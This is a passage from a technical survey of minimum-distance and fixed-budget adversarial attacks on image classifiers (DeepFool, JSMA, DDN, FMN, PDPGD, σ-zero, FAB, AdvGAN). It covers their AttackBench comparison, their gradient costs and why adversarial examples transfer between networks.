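Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and say that it may not converge to the smallest change. Two pixels are enough to show why. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, and let the margin be

$$m(a,b) = 0.3 - a - 0.5b - 5b^2$$

At the original image, $a$ lowers the margin twice as fast as $b$, so DeepFool moves to $(0.24, 0.12)$, a distance of 0.27. The margin there is $-0.072$, so the label has changed and the attack stops.

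The nearest boundary point is at about $(0.077, 0.167)$, a distance of 0.18 from the original image. Reaching it mostly requires changing the second pixel, whose effect grows as it changes, but the gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this growth. DeepFool has also gone past the boundary. Shortening the same change would bring it to $(0.20, 0.10)$, at a distance of 0.22, but getting from there to 0.18 requires a change of direction, and DeepFool has no step that makes one after the label has changed.

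The error can be large on real networks. Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool and their own attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. DeepFool's successful changes had an average $L_2$ length of 4.96, compared with 1.84 for the attack by Rony and colleagues.

### The saliency-map attack

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) designed an attack to change as few pixels as possible. The attack, often called JSMA, starts from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel. They used the logits as outputs because softmax produced extreme derivatives.

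The attack scores pixels in pairs. For each pair, let $A$ be the sum of the two derivatives of the target's logit, and let $B$ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other logits. If the attacker is brightening pixels, a pair qualifies when $A$ is positive and $B$ is negative, and its score is $A \times |B|$. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
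2. Score every pair of pixels that has not yet been used.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to 1 and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit, and otherwise return to line 1.

The attack scores pixels in pairs because too few single pixels meet both conditions. In one of Papernot and colleagues' examples, the first pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a total of 0.1 for the other classes. The second has $-0.5$ and $-6$. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have $A = 4.5$ and $B = -5.9$, for a score of about 26.6.

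The search never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues ran 270,000 targeted attacks with a limit of 112 changed pixels, or 14.29% of the image. The attacks succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful ones changed an average of 32 pixels. Attacks that darkened pixels instead succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The limit has some support from a test with human participants, who correctly named about 90% of altered digits below it and 71% above it.

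Unlike the margin, the score has the weakness that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change $A$ and $B$, even though all the probabilities stay the same. In the three-pixel classifier, the target's logit is fixed at 0, so $A$ is zero for every pair and the attack rejects them all. Writing the two logits as $m/2$ and $-m/2$ describes the same classifier, but some pairs then qualify.

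The attack needs a lot of computation because it searches over so many pairs of input values. Each round takes only two gradients, one for the target's logit and one for the sum of the others. But an MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and an Inception v3 image, with 268,203 colour values, has about 36 billion pairs. (Carlini and Wagner's figure is about twice this, presumably because it counts each pair in both orders.) The attack failed on ImageNet in their 2016 comparison because it needed too much computation, so the result does not show that it is ineffective there. Matyasko and Chau later ran it on Restricted ImageNet, a version with a few broad classes, but the computation required limited them to one target class per image.

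### Searching over the budget

A fixed-budget attack can also find small changes if the attacker runs it repeatedly, choosing the budgets by bisection as for the penalty weight. The search starts with one budget that fails and one that succeeds. For FGSM on the three-pixel classifier, starting with 0 and 0.3, the next budgets tested are 0.15 (success), 0.075 (failure), 0.1125 (failure), 0.131 (success) and 0.122 (success). The exact threshold is 0.12. Ten rounds would narrow the range to 0.0003 and would require 400 gradient computations with 40-step PGD.

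This works because, at the smallest budget that allows any success, the only changes that reach the boundary are the nearest ones.

Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, but it may not be true of real attacks. On the one-dimensional curve, FGSM succeeds only for budgets between about 0.061 and 0.272, so an attacker who starts at 0.3 and doubles the budget after every failure will never succeed. Trying a grid of budgets in increasing order avoids this problem but takes more runs.

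Comparisons can be unfair if they don't search for the smallest budget that fools each image. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM, they gave FGSM a single budget for each network, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images. Most images therefore received a larger change than they needed. They also measured the changes in $L_2$, although FGSM's sign step is designed for $L_\infty$. These two choices partly explain why they found FGSM's changes to be about five times as large as DeepFool's, and more than ten times as large on ImageNet.

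### Decoupled Direction and Norm

The budget search wastes gradients by running a whole attack at each trial budget. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), by Rony and colleagues, adjusts the budget after every gradient step instead. It is an $L_2$ attack, and its budget is the radius of a sphere around the original image:

1. Start at the original image with a radius of 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, scale it to length $\alpha$ and add it to the change.
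3. Multiply the radius by $1-\gamma$ if the current image already fools the network, or by $1+\gamma$ if it does not.
4. Stretch or shrink the change so that its length equals the new radius.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range and, if the result has to be an ordinary image file, round them.
6. Return to line 2 until the steps run out, and keep the closest successful image.

For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the target's cross-entropy in line 2.

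The method takes only the direction of the change from the gradient and only its length from the yes-or-no test, hence its name, so it needs no penalty weight to balance the two. The gradient of cross-entropy varies widely in size, which would make a single learning rate hard to choose, and scaling the gradient in line 2 removes this variation.

Rony and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05 and decreased $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 during the run. They chose $\gamma$ so that 100 consecutive successes would shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that an image file can hold.

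On the three-pixel classifier, the original image fails the test, so the first radius is 1.05. That change succeeds, and the radius then falls by 5% at a time to 0.203. The next radius, 0.193, is too small, so the radius grows to 0.2029, shrinks to 0.1927, and keeps alternating. Each failure followed by a success multiplies the radius by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, which brings the smallest successful change down to 0.2004 by the 45th iteration.

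On the curved two-pixel example, DDN can also correct its direction. At $(0.20, 0.10)$, where DeepFool's line crosses the boundary, the loss rises fastest along $(1, 1.5)$. A step that way turns the change towards the second pixel. The boundary is closer in this new direction, so DDN can shrink the radius further. The change stops turning when it points the same way as the gradient, as it does at the nearest boundary point.

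Using 100 gradients per MNIST digit, DDN found adversarial examples at an average distance within 5% of what the full Carlini–Wagner search achieved with about 54,000 gradients. This made DDN fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues trained networks on its examples, pulling any that lay beyond a maximum distance back to that distance. Against $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, their MNIST network was 87.2% accurate, compared with 67.3% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. This comparison is a weak test of the training method because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against $L_\infty$ changes.

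### Fast Minimum-Norm

DDN's rescaling step makes sense only for some norms. Under $L_0$, for example, multiplying a change by 0.95 doesn't alter the number of changed pixels. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the sphere with a limit on the norm. Its attack, FMN, shortens a change only if it exceeds the limit. For $L_0$, it keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. FMN also has versions for $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$.

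FMN replaces cross-entropy with the margin, which is less prone to vanishing gradients. The margin also lets it estimate a limit instead of starting from an arbitrary radius. Until the first success, it sets

$$\epsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla m(x+\delta)\|_q}$$

where $q$ marks the dual norm. The fraction is the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool uses. On the three-pixel classifier it gives 0.20 under $L_2$ and 0.12 under $L_\infty$ straight away. *HO-FMN* describes a variant that starts with no limit at all, so that the first steps can explore freely.

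After the first success, FMN shrinks and grows the limit much as DDN does, but each reduction sets the limit no higher than the smallest successful distance so far. As the run proceeds, FMN also changes the limit by a smaller percentage, which damps the oscillation around the boundary, whereas DDN keeps the percentage at 5%.

An attacker can start FMN from an image of another class, after a ten-step binary search along the line between that image and the original. Pintor and colleagues say that FMN rarely needs more than 100 steps to bring the distance within 10% of its value after 1,000 steps, but it needed more than 100 in 13 of the 56 combinations of network, norm and attack goal that they tested. None of those 13 used the $L_\infty$ norm.

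*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) rewrites FMN so that the user supplies the loss, the step-size schedule and the rule that turns gradients into updates.

### A penalty weight that changes during the run

PDPGD, Matyasko and Chau's own attack, keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight at every step. They describe the attack as a game between two players. One changes the image to minimise

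$$\lambda_1\|\delta\| + \lambda_2 \log\left(1+e^{m(x+\delta)}\right)$$

The second player controls the two weights, which are positive and sum to 1. It raises $\lambda_2$ to give misclassification more weight if the network still predicts the correct label, and gives distance more weight after a success. The formula printed for this player would do the opposite if read as an ordinary 0–1 indicator, but the text makes the intended direction clear.

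The two players optimise different functions, because the first player's function is smooth and the second's uses the actual yes-or-no condition. The theory that Matyasko and Chau cite guarantees only a weak kind of equilibrium.

On the three-pixel classifier, the first player's objective is the L-BFGS objective with unsquared distance. Its solution lies on the boundary when the distance weight $\lambda_1$ is 1.5 times the loss weight $\lambda_2$, so PDPGD would have to settle near $\lambda_1 = 0.6$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.4$. PDPGD adjusts the weights and the image together, and Matyasko and Chau ran it for 500 steps in their tests.

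For norms without useful derivatives, PDPGD adds a proximal step. It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, and the proximal step then balances staying close to the new point against having a small norm. Under $L_1$, this moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, as in the elastic-net attack. Under $L_0$, it sets entries with magnitude below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0.01, a change of $(0.05, -0.004, 0.012)$ becomes $(0.05, 0, 0.012)$.

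### A smooth count of changed pixels

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, deal with $L_0$ by making the count itself differentiable. They replace it with

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A value that changes by 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum, one that changes by 0.01 contributes 0.09, and one that does not change contributes nothing. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and almost zero for large ones, so gradient descent pushes the small changes towards zero and has little effect on the large ones.

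σ-zero minimises the clipped margin plus this sum divided by the number of input values. It scales every gradient so that its largest entry is 1. Before the attack succeeds, the margin usually dominates the gradient, because the division makes the other term small. After a success, the clipped margin is flat and only the sparsity term remains, which the scaling restores to full strength. This is how the attack manages with one fixed weight for every image. Cinà and colleagues attribute the alternation to an extra term that adds 1 to the loss while the label is correct. But they set that term's gradient to zero, so it cannot affect the direction of any step.

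Many entries of the perturbation would end up close to zero without reaching it, and $L_0$ would still count them. After every step, σ-zero therefore sets to zero all entries whose magnitude is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises after a success and falls after a failure. DDN uses the same kind of feedback to adjust the length of the whole perturbation.

### Following the boundary from the other side

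The attacks described so far usually start at or near the original image, where a confident network may have almost no useful gradient. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that starts from an image the network already labels differently, such as a photograph of another class. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line to the original finds a point near the decision boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original.

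At each iteration it uses the gradient of the margin, $b$, to approximate the boundary as a flat plane. It then chooses the step $s$ from the current image $\tilde{x}$ that solves

$$\min_s \|\tilde{x}+s-x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top s = -m(\tilde{x}), \;\; \|s\|_2^2 \le r, \;\; \tilde{x}+s \in [0,1]^n$$

The first condition keeps the image on the plane. (The printed version lacks the minus sign, which makes no difference when the image is exactly on the boundary.) The second limits the step to a trust region, a neighbourhood small enough for the plane to be a reasonable approximation.

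The curved two-pixel example shows the advantage of continuing after the first success. Suppose the binary search ends at $(0.20, 0.10)$, a distance of 0.224. The plane there leads to $(0.108, 0.162)$, at a distance of 0.194, and a second step leads to $(0.079, 0.166)$, at 0.184, which is the minimum distance to three decimal places.

Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary. Their results on the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues fit this argument well, with their attack reaching a median $L_2$ distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. However, their attack needs a misclassified starting image and must solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

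The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is closer to DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it projects onto linearised class boundaries, but it includes the box constraint in the projection and adds a pull back towards the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) claims that FAB resists gradient masking because it needs no step size and is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. FAB still has other settings to choose, and Pintor and colleagues tuned two of them, a cap on the pull towards the original and a factor that extends each step beyond the estimated boundary.

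### Which parts come from which family

The table sorts each method's components by the family that used them first. "Surrogate" stands for the surrogate-objective family.

| Method | Function | Treatment of size | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Surrogate: differences of logits | Neither: shortest step to a linearised boundary | Neither: Newton steps |
| Saliency-map attack | Neither: product of logit derivatives | Loss-ascent: hard limit, on the number of pixels | Neither: greedy search over pairs |
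| PGD with a budget search | Loss-ascent: cross-entropy | Loss-ascent: hard limit, changed between runs | Loss-ascent: projected steps |
| DDN | Loss-ascent: cross-entropy | Loss-ascent: fixed length, changed at every step | Loss-ascent: normalised steps |
| FMN | Surrogate: margin | Loss-ascent: hard limit, changed at every step | Loss-ascent: normalised steps |
| PDPGD | Surrogate: smoothed margin | Surrogate: penalty, with a changing weight | Surrogate: Adam, with proximal steps for some norms |
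| σ-zero | Surrogate: clipped margin | Surrogate: penalty, plus a changing threshold | Loss-ascent: normalised steps |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack | Surrogate: margin | Neither: distance minimised along the boundary | Neither: trust-region steps |

FAB belongs with DeepFool in all three columns. DDN solves the minimum-distance problem, which the surrogate-objective family was built for, using only components from the loss-ascent family. Despite its similar name, PDPGD shares only the clipping of pixels to the valid range with PGD.

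## Distance, cost and transfer compared

Most of the comparisons so far come from people who had just invented one of the attacks. They picked the networks, chose or wrote the code for the rival attacks, and often let some attacks run far longer than others. AttackBench, a benchmark that Cinà and colleagues presented at the 2025 AAAI conference, removes most of these differences.

### The same allowance for every attack

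Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of about 20 gradient attacks, from six public libraries and from the inventors' own code. They counted each norm separately, so code that works in both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ counts twice. They ran every implementation on the same images and networks, with at most 2,000 passes per image. Forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute the gradient, count equally, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps of PGD.

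The CIFAR-10 part covers the whole test set and five networks. One network is undefended, one has a certified defence (with a proof of robustness for some images), two were adversarially trained in different ways, and one has a defence that hides useful gradients. The ImageNet part covers 5,000 images, four networks and 35 of the implementations.

The benchmark code sits between the attack and the network, counts the passes and stores the closest adversarial example found so far. Once an attack has used all its allowed passes, the code returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no further information about the network.

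Fixed-budget attacks aren't designed to find the smallest change, so the benchmark searches for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds. According to the extended version by Cinà and colleagues, the first trial budget under $L_\infty$ is 1/255. The search doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then bisects the interval between them. With ten trials, each run of the attack gets only about 100 steps.

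### How the score works

For each network, Cinà and colleagues combine all the attacks by keeping the shortest distance that any of them found for each image. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which this combined attack fools the network on every image, and let $\rho$ be the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Plotting accuracy against budget gives a falling curve. If $A$ is the area under one attack's curve up to $\epsilon_0$, and $A_*$ is the area for the combined attack, the score is

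$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}$$

It is 100% for an attack that matches the best distance on every image and 0% for one that finds nothing within $\epsilon_0$. (The published formula has the accuracy at $\epsilon_0$ in place of $\rho$, which would be zero for the combined attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* restates the score with the accuracy on unaltered images, which must be what Cinà and colleagues meant.)

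For example, suppose a network labels three images correctly, and the best distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$. Another attack needs distances of 0.15 and 0.3 for the first two images and fails on the third. Its score is $(0.35 + 0.2)/(0.4 + 0.3)$, or 79%, although it moved two images 50% farther than necessary and missed the third. If the third image's best distance had been 1.0, the same attack would have scored 91%. A single image that needs a large perturbation can therefore raise every score, so a gap of a few points near the top may mean a substantial difference in distance.

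### Results on CIFAR-10

Auto-PGD scored highest under $L_\infty$, with 97.6 for its targeted version, which tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result, and 97.5 for the ordinary one. The basic iterative method scored 94.6 and PGD 93.2. The single gradient-sign step scored 62.9, and the weakest versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 62.5.

Under $L_2$, DDN and Auto-PGD tied at 92.9. The extended version gives scores for each network, and the table shows one implementation of each attack. Of the two adversarially trained networks, "calibrated" learned to be less confident on altered images, and "augmented" trained with data augmentation.

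| Attack, $L_2$ | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | Gradient-hiding | Augmented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| Single gradient step | 45.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 38.2 |

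DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first, but they did best on different networks. DDN was about eight points better on the certified network, and Auto-PGD was almost ten points better on the one with masked gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack was only about two points behind DDN on the undefended and augmented networks, and most of its deficit came from the other three. A different mix of networks would therefore have produced a different ranking.

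### Why the Carlini–Wagner attack may deserve better

AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 passes per image, far fewer than the Carlini–Wagner attack normally uses. Most implementations run up to 10,000 steps for each penalty weight they try, so Cinà and colleagues changed their settings to fit the whole search within the limit. This leaves the attack about 1,000 gradients per image, whereas Rony and colleagues measured about 36,000 for the full search on CIFAR-10. Its AttackBench scores are a fair guide to how it performs under that limit, but they don't measure how close its adversarial examples can get to the original images with more time.

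Apart from this change, all the attacks ran with their default settings, which suits attacks designed to need no tuning, such as Auto-PGD. All the attacks were also untargeted, whereas Carlini and Wagner designed theirs to reach a chosen class, and in their own tests its lead was clearest on hard targets.

The $L_\infty$ averages are especially hard to interpret because scores vary widely between networks. The AdvLib and ART libraries' versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack both average about 63. AdvLib's version scored 94.9 on the augmented network and 0.6 on the calibrated one. It fooled the calibrated network on every image, so the low score must reflect very large changes to the images. ART's version scored 42.3 on the undefended network and 81.1 on the augmented one.

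### The same attack in different code

Five libraries' versions of the $L_2$ Carlini–Wagner attack averaged from 65 to 82 on the same five networks. One reason for such gaps is that some code computes the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracts them, which gives the same result as taking the gradient of their difference but needs twice as many backward passes. That code therefore completes fewer attack steps when the number of passes is capped.

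Restarts cause a similar problem. ART's version of Auto-PGD starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. Under $L_1$ on CIFAR-10, ART's version scored 25.6 and the original scored 90.9. The extra starts used up the passes before the search reached small budgets, though they might have helped in a test without a cap on passes.

There was another large gap on ImageNet under $L_\infty$, where the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1 and AdvLib's version scored 97. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio by default, but the programs also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Two other results also make it unlikely that the loss is the only cause. On CIFAR-10, the original code averaged 97.5, slightly better than AdvLib's 96.2. On the same ImageNet networks, the basic iterative method,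 which Kurakin and colleagues defined with cross-entropy, scored 98. A fair test would change only the loss within one program.

The code affects running times even more than it affects scores. AdvLib's PGD and another library's basic iterative method each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per image, but their longest runs took 282 and 692 seconds respectively. AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own budget, which suits the budget search. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the two methods took almost the same time, 10.0 and 10.2 seconds. Auto-PGD also moved ahead of its targeted version, scoring 98.5 against 97.7.

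Scores at the lower end of the tables may be unreliable. On the undefended network, a third library's version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, about the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack. By the definition above, its score should be near zero, but its $L_\infty$ entry is 66, higher than the 56.2 for FGSM, which fooled the network on 99.8% of images. Failures must have been scored some other way in the tables. This should matter little for the top attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

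### Does the order hold in 2025 and 2026?

On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor promise continual additions but describe the same 102 implementations. The 2025 summary in *Evaluating the Evaluators* also describes these 102, and lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the attacks that consistently beat the rest. "Consistently" is too strong for PDPGD, which led under $L_1$ on CIFAR-10 with 93.2 but scored only 39.3 under $L_0$.

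*Adversarial Frontiers*, a newer paper with some of the same authors, studies how to divide a fixed number of passes among seven minimum-distance attacks. Some of the attacks use several random starts, and all of them can use target classes. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack would improve the combined score most per additional pass. The researchers chose the division on 17 defended networks and tested it on 13 others.

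The pool includes one new attack, a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts the budget during a single run, whereas AttackBench repeated the whole attack at each trial budget. The new version sets its first budget from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. It then shrinks the budget after a success and grows it after a failure, as FMN does, and changes the step size in proportion. It keeps Auto-PGD's checkpoints.

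With 12,000 passes per image, the procedure divided them like this:

| Attack | Passes under $L_\infty$ | Passes under $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with a changing budget | 7,500 | 2,900 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 0 |
| Penalty methods with a changing weight | 3,500 | 9,100 |
| DDN | Not available | 0 |

The penalty methods are PDPGD under $L_\infty$ and, under $L_2$, a close relative of PDPGD and an augmented Lagrangian attack. The augmented Lagrangian attack also penalises failure to fool the network and keeps adjusting the weight of that penalty.

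Projected steps therefore still dominate under $L_\infty$, as they did in AttackBench. Under $L_2$, however, about three quarters of the passes go to methods that keep a penalty, the idea behind the surrogate-objective family. DDN gets none, although it ranked first in AttackBench. Even a strong attack gets no passes if it mostly repeats the others' successes, because the procedure allocates passes to attacks that find examples the others miss.

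*Adversarial Frontiers* also compares these combinations with AutoAttack at the usual budgets. Under $L_2$, the 12,000-pass combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks and left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. Under $L_\infty$, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points.

Over the full range of budgets, the new combinations look even better, beating or matching AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks under $L_\infty$. But AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is, a problem that doesn't affect the comparison at single budgets.

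### Gradients per image

Counting gradients lets us compare how much computation the methods need, regardless of the computer or the quality of the code. The table combines the counts from this and earlier sections.

| Method | Gradients per image |
|---|---|
| FGSM, with or without a random start | 1 |
| PGD as used in training | 7 |
| DeepFool, original code, undefended CIFAR-10 network | 24 |
| PGD as used in testing, per random start | 40 to 100 |
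| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$, one fixed weight | up to 100 |
| DDN and FMN | 100 to 1,000 |
| PGD with 40 steps at ten trial budgets | 400 |
| Both Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack | up to 1,000 |
| L-BFGS, eight weights | up to about 1,200 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$, full search over the weight | 21,000 to 54,000 |
| Trained generator | 0, after training |

The count leaves out some work, such as the saliency-map attack's comparison of pixel pairs and AutoAttack's random search, which uses thousands of forward passes but no gradients.

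Adversarial training limits the attack's computation most tightly, because the attack has to run again for every image each time the weights change. An ordinary weight update needs one gradient per image, compared with two for FGSM, eight for seven-step PGD and 101 for 100-step DDN. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with the full Carlini–Wagner search would take 1.8 billion gradients, enough for 36,000 ordinary passes. FGSM with a random start and short runs of PGD are the natural choices, although single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting.

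When a test uses one agreed budget, a fixed-budget attack spends all its effort at that budget and can stop at the first success. The number of passes it needs therefore depends on the network. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, AutoAttack's average under $L_\infty$ ranged from 192 passes on a network that it fooled on every image to 6,691 on one that remained 67.8% accurate, which comes to nearly 10,000 passes for each image it failed to fool. The most robust networks take the most passes to test because no attack in the ensemble succeeds early.

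One run of a minimum-distance attack gives the distance to the boundary and the network's accuracy at every budget. The alternative is to repeat a fixed-budget attack at different budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) did this with a line search followed by a binary search on $\epsilon$, to plot accuracy against budget. AttackBench's $L_\infty$ results suggest that this approach estimates the distance with little loss of accuracy, since Auto-PGD with a budget search beat every attack designed to minimise distance.

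The full curve of accuracy against perturbation budget can change which defence looks best, because a ranking at the standard budget may not hold at twice that budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten $L_2$ budgets, and 17 of them changed rank by at least five places across those budgets.

*Adversarial Frontiers* also proposes a way to save passes when comparing a new defence with an established one. The evaluator attacks the new network with 4,000 passes per image. If its curve already lies below the established network's curve after 12,000 passes, the evaluator rejects the new defence, because further passes can only lower its curve. This shows that the new network would do worse under the same 12,000-pass test, but not that it is truly less robust, because a stronger attack could lower the established network's curve as well.

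### Generators that pay in advance

Both families compute each adversarial example from scratch. Baluja and Fischer's *Adversarial Transformation Networks* instead does almost all the computation in advance, by training a second network, the generator, to take an image and output an altered copy. The training objective adds the distance between the two images to a term for the target network's output, much like the objective of the L-BFGS attack. But L-BFGS adjusts the pixels of one image, while training adjusts the generator's weights to minimize this objective on average over many images.

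The second term also trains the generator to make the target network rank the chosen class first and leave the rest of its ranking unchanged, which is a stricter goal than causing a wrong label. Each generator learns to produce one target class, so covering all ten digits takes ten generators.

AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a third network, a discriminator that learns to tell altered images from real ones. The generator $G$ outputs the change itself, and its training minimises

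$$L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$$

The first term is low when the target network makes the desired mistake. The second is low when the discriminator classifies the altered image as real. The third penalises only changes longer than $c$, which is a length here rather than a penalty weight.

Xiao and colleagues timed the production of 1,000 adversarial examples. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM took 0.06 seconds and an optimisation-based attack took more than three hours. The AdvGAN time excludes training the generator. Suppose training makes 50 passes over MNIST's 60,000 digits and uses one gradient through the target network per digit in each pass. That is 3 million gradients, enough for a 100-step attack on 30,000 digits, or three times the MNIST test set. A generator therefore saves no computation in an ordinary robustness test.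 It is worth training for an attacker who has a very large or endless supply of images, or who has to act immediately.

The generator is also somewhat less reliable than per-instance attacks. AdvGAN fooled three undefended MNIST networks on 97.1% to 98.3% of digits, and two CIFAR-10 networks on 94.7% and 99.3% of images. The Carlini–Wagner attacks reached 100% on comparable undefended networks. A generator has to use one set of weights for every image, while a per-instance method can keep optimizing the perturbation for a difficult image.

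Once a generator is trained, its user can attack new images without access to the target. An attacker with no access at all can train the generator against a substitute model. AdvGAN's best-known result came from a public contest in which entrants attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network without seeing its weights. AdvGAN took first place by reducing the network's accuracy to 92.76%, though plain PGD with full access had already reduced it to about 89%.

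### Why changes transfer, and why longer ones transfer better

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can still attack it through a substitute model, if the adversarial examples transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer in 2013 with three digit classifiers. The first two had different architectures but were trained on the same half of the MNIST training set. The third had the same architecture as the first but was trained on the other half. Changes that fooled the first network on every digit caused 26.2% error on the second and 5.9% on the third, while random noise of similar size caused 2% to 3%. When they scaled up the same changes from an average distortion of 0.062 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% on the second network and 43% on the third.

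In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether different classifiers make the same mistake on FGSM examples computed on their maxout network. On digits that both the maxout network and the other classifier got wrong, a linear softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and a radial basis function network 54.3%. Guessing among nine wrong labels would give about 11%. They explained the agreement by their linear hypothesis: if networks trained on the same task behave like roughly the same linear classifier, a change aligned with one network's weights will also be aligned with another's. The lower figure for the radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear, fits this explanation.

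The three-pixel classifier can show why length matters. Take it as the substitute, with weights $(2,-1,2)$ and a margin of 0.6 at $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and let the real target have the margin

$$m'(x) = 2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 + 0.1$$

which is also 0.6 at that point. The shortest $L_2$ change on the substitute has length 0.20 and lowers the target's margin by only 0.53, so the target still gives the correct label. A change in the same direction succeeds once its length passes 0.225. An FGSM step of 0.15 per pixel has length 0.26 and lowers the target's margin by 0.75, so it transfers easily. The minimum-distance example stops at the substitute's boundary and has nothing left over for a target whose boundary lies elsewhere.

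### The confidence setting and transfer

Carlini and Wagner's parameter $\kappa$ supplies the missing margin by requiring the wrong class to lead by $\kappa$ logits. In the example above, $\kappa = 0.1$ lengthens the change to 0.233, which is enough to take the target's margin to $-0.02$.

They measured the effect with two networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST training set. As $\kappa$ rose from 0 to about 20, the share of examples that transferred rose almost linearly, then levelled off close to 100%. Transfer from an undefended network to a distilled one required a somewhat larger $\kappa$.

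A surrogate-objective attack can therefore transfer very well, but only by giving up the smallest possible change.

### One step, many steps and momentum

Among loss-ascent methods, Kurakin and colleagues found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that single-step examples transferred better than those from repeated steps, even though repeated steps were much stronger on the source network. Between two copies of Inception v3 with different starting weights, roughly half of the FGSM examples transferred. The share was a little lower for the basic iterative method and well below a fifth for repeated least-likely-class steps. They concluded that single steps were the best choice against a network whose weights the attacker can't see.

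One explanation for the weaker transfer of iterative attacks is that repeated steps fit the source network too closely. Each new gradient reflects the curvature of that network's loss near the current image, and another network's loss may not curve in the same places. FGSM's perturbation is also usually longer in $L_2$ at the same $L_\infty$ budget, which probably contributes to the difference. FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, apart from clipping, while repeated steps leave many pixels short of the limit because their gradients change sign between steps.

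Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found a way to keep the strength of repeated steps and improve transfer as well. Their method adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and follows the sign of the total:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{k+1})\}$$

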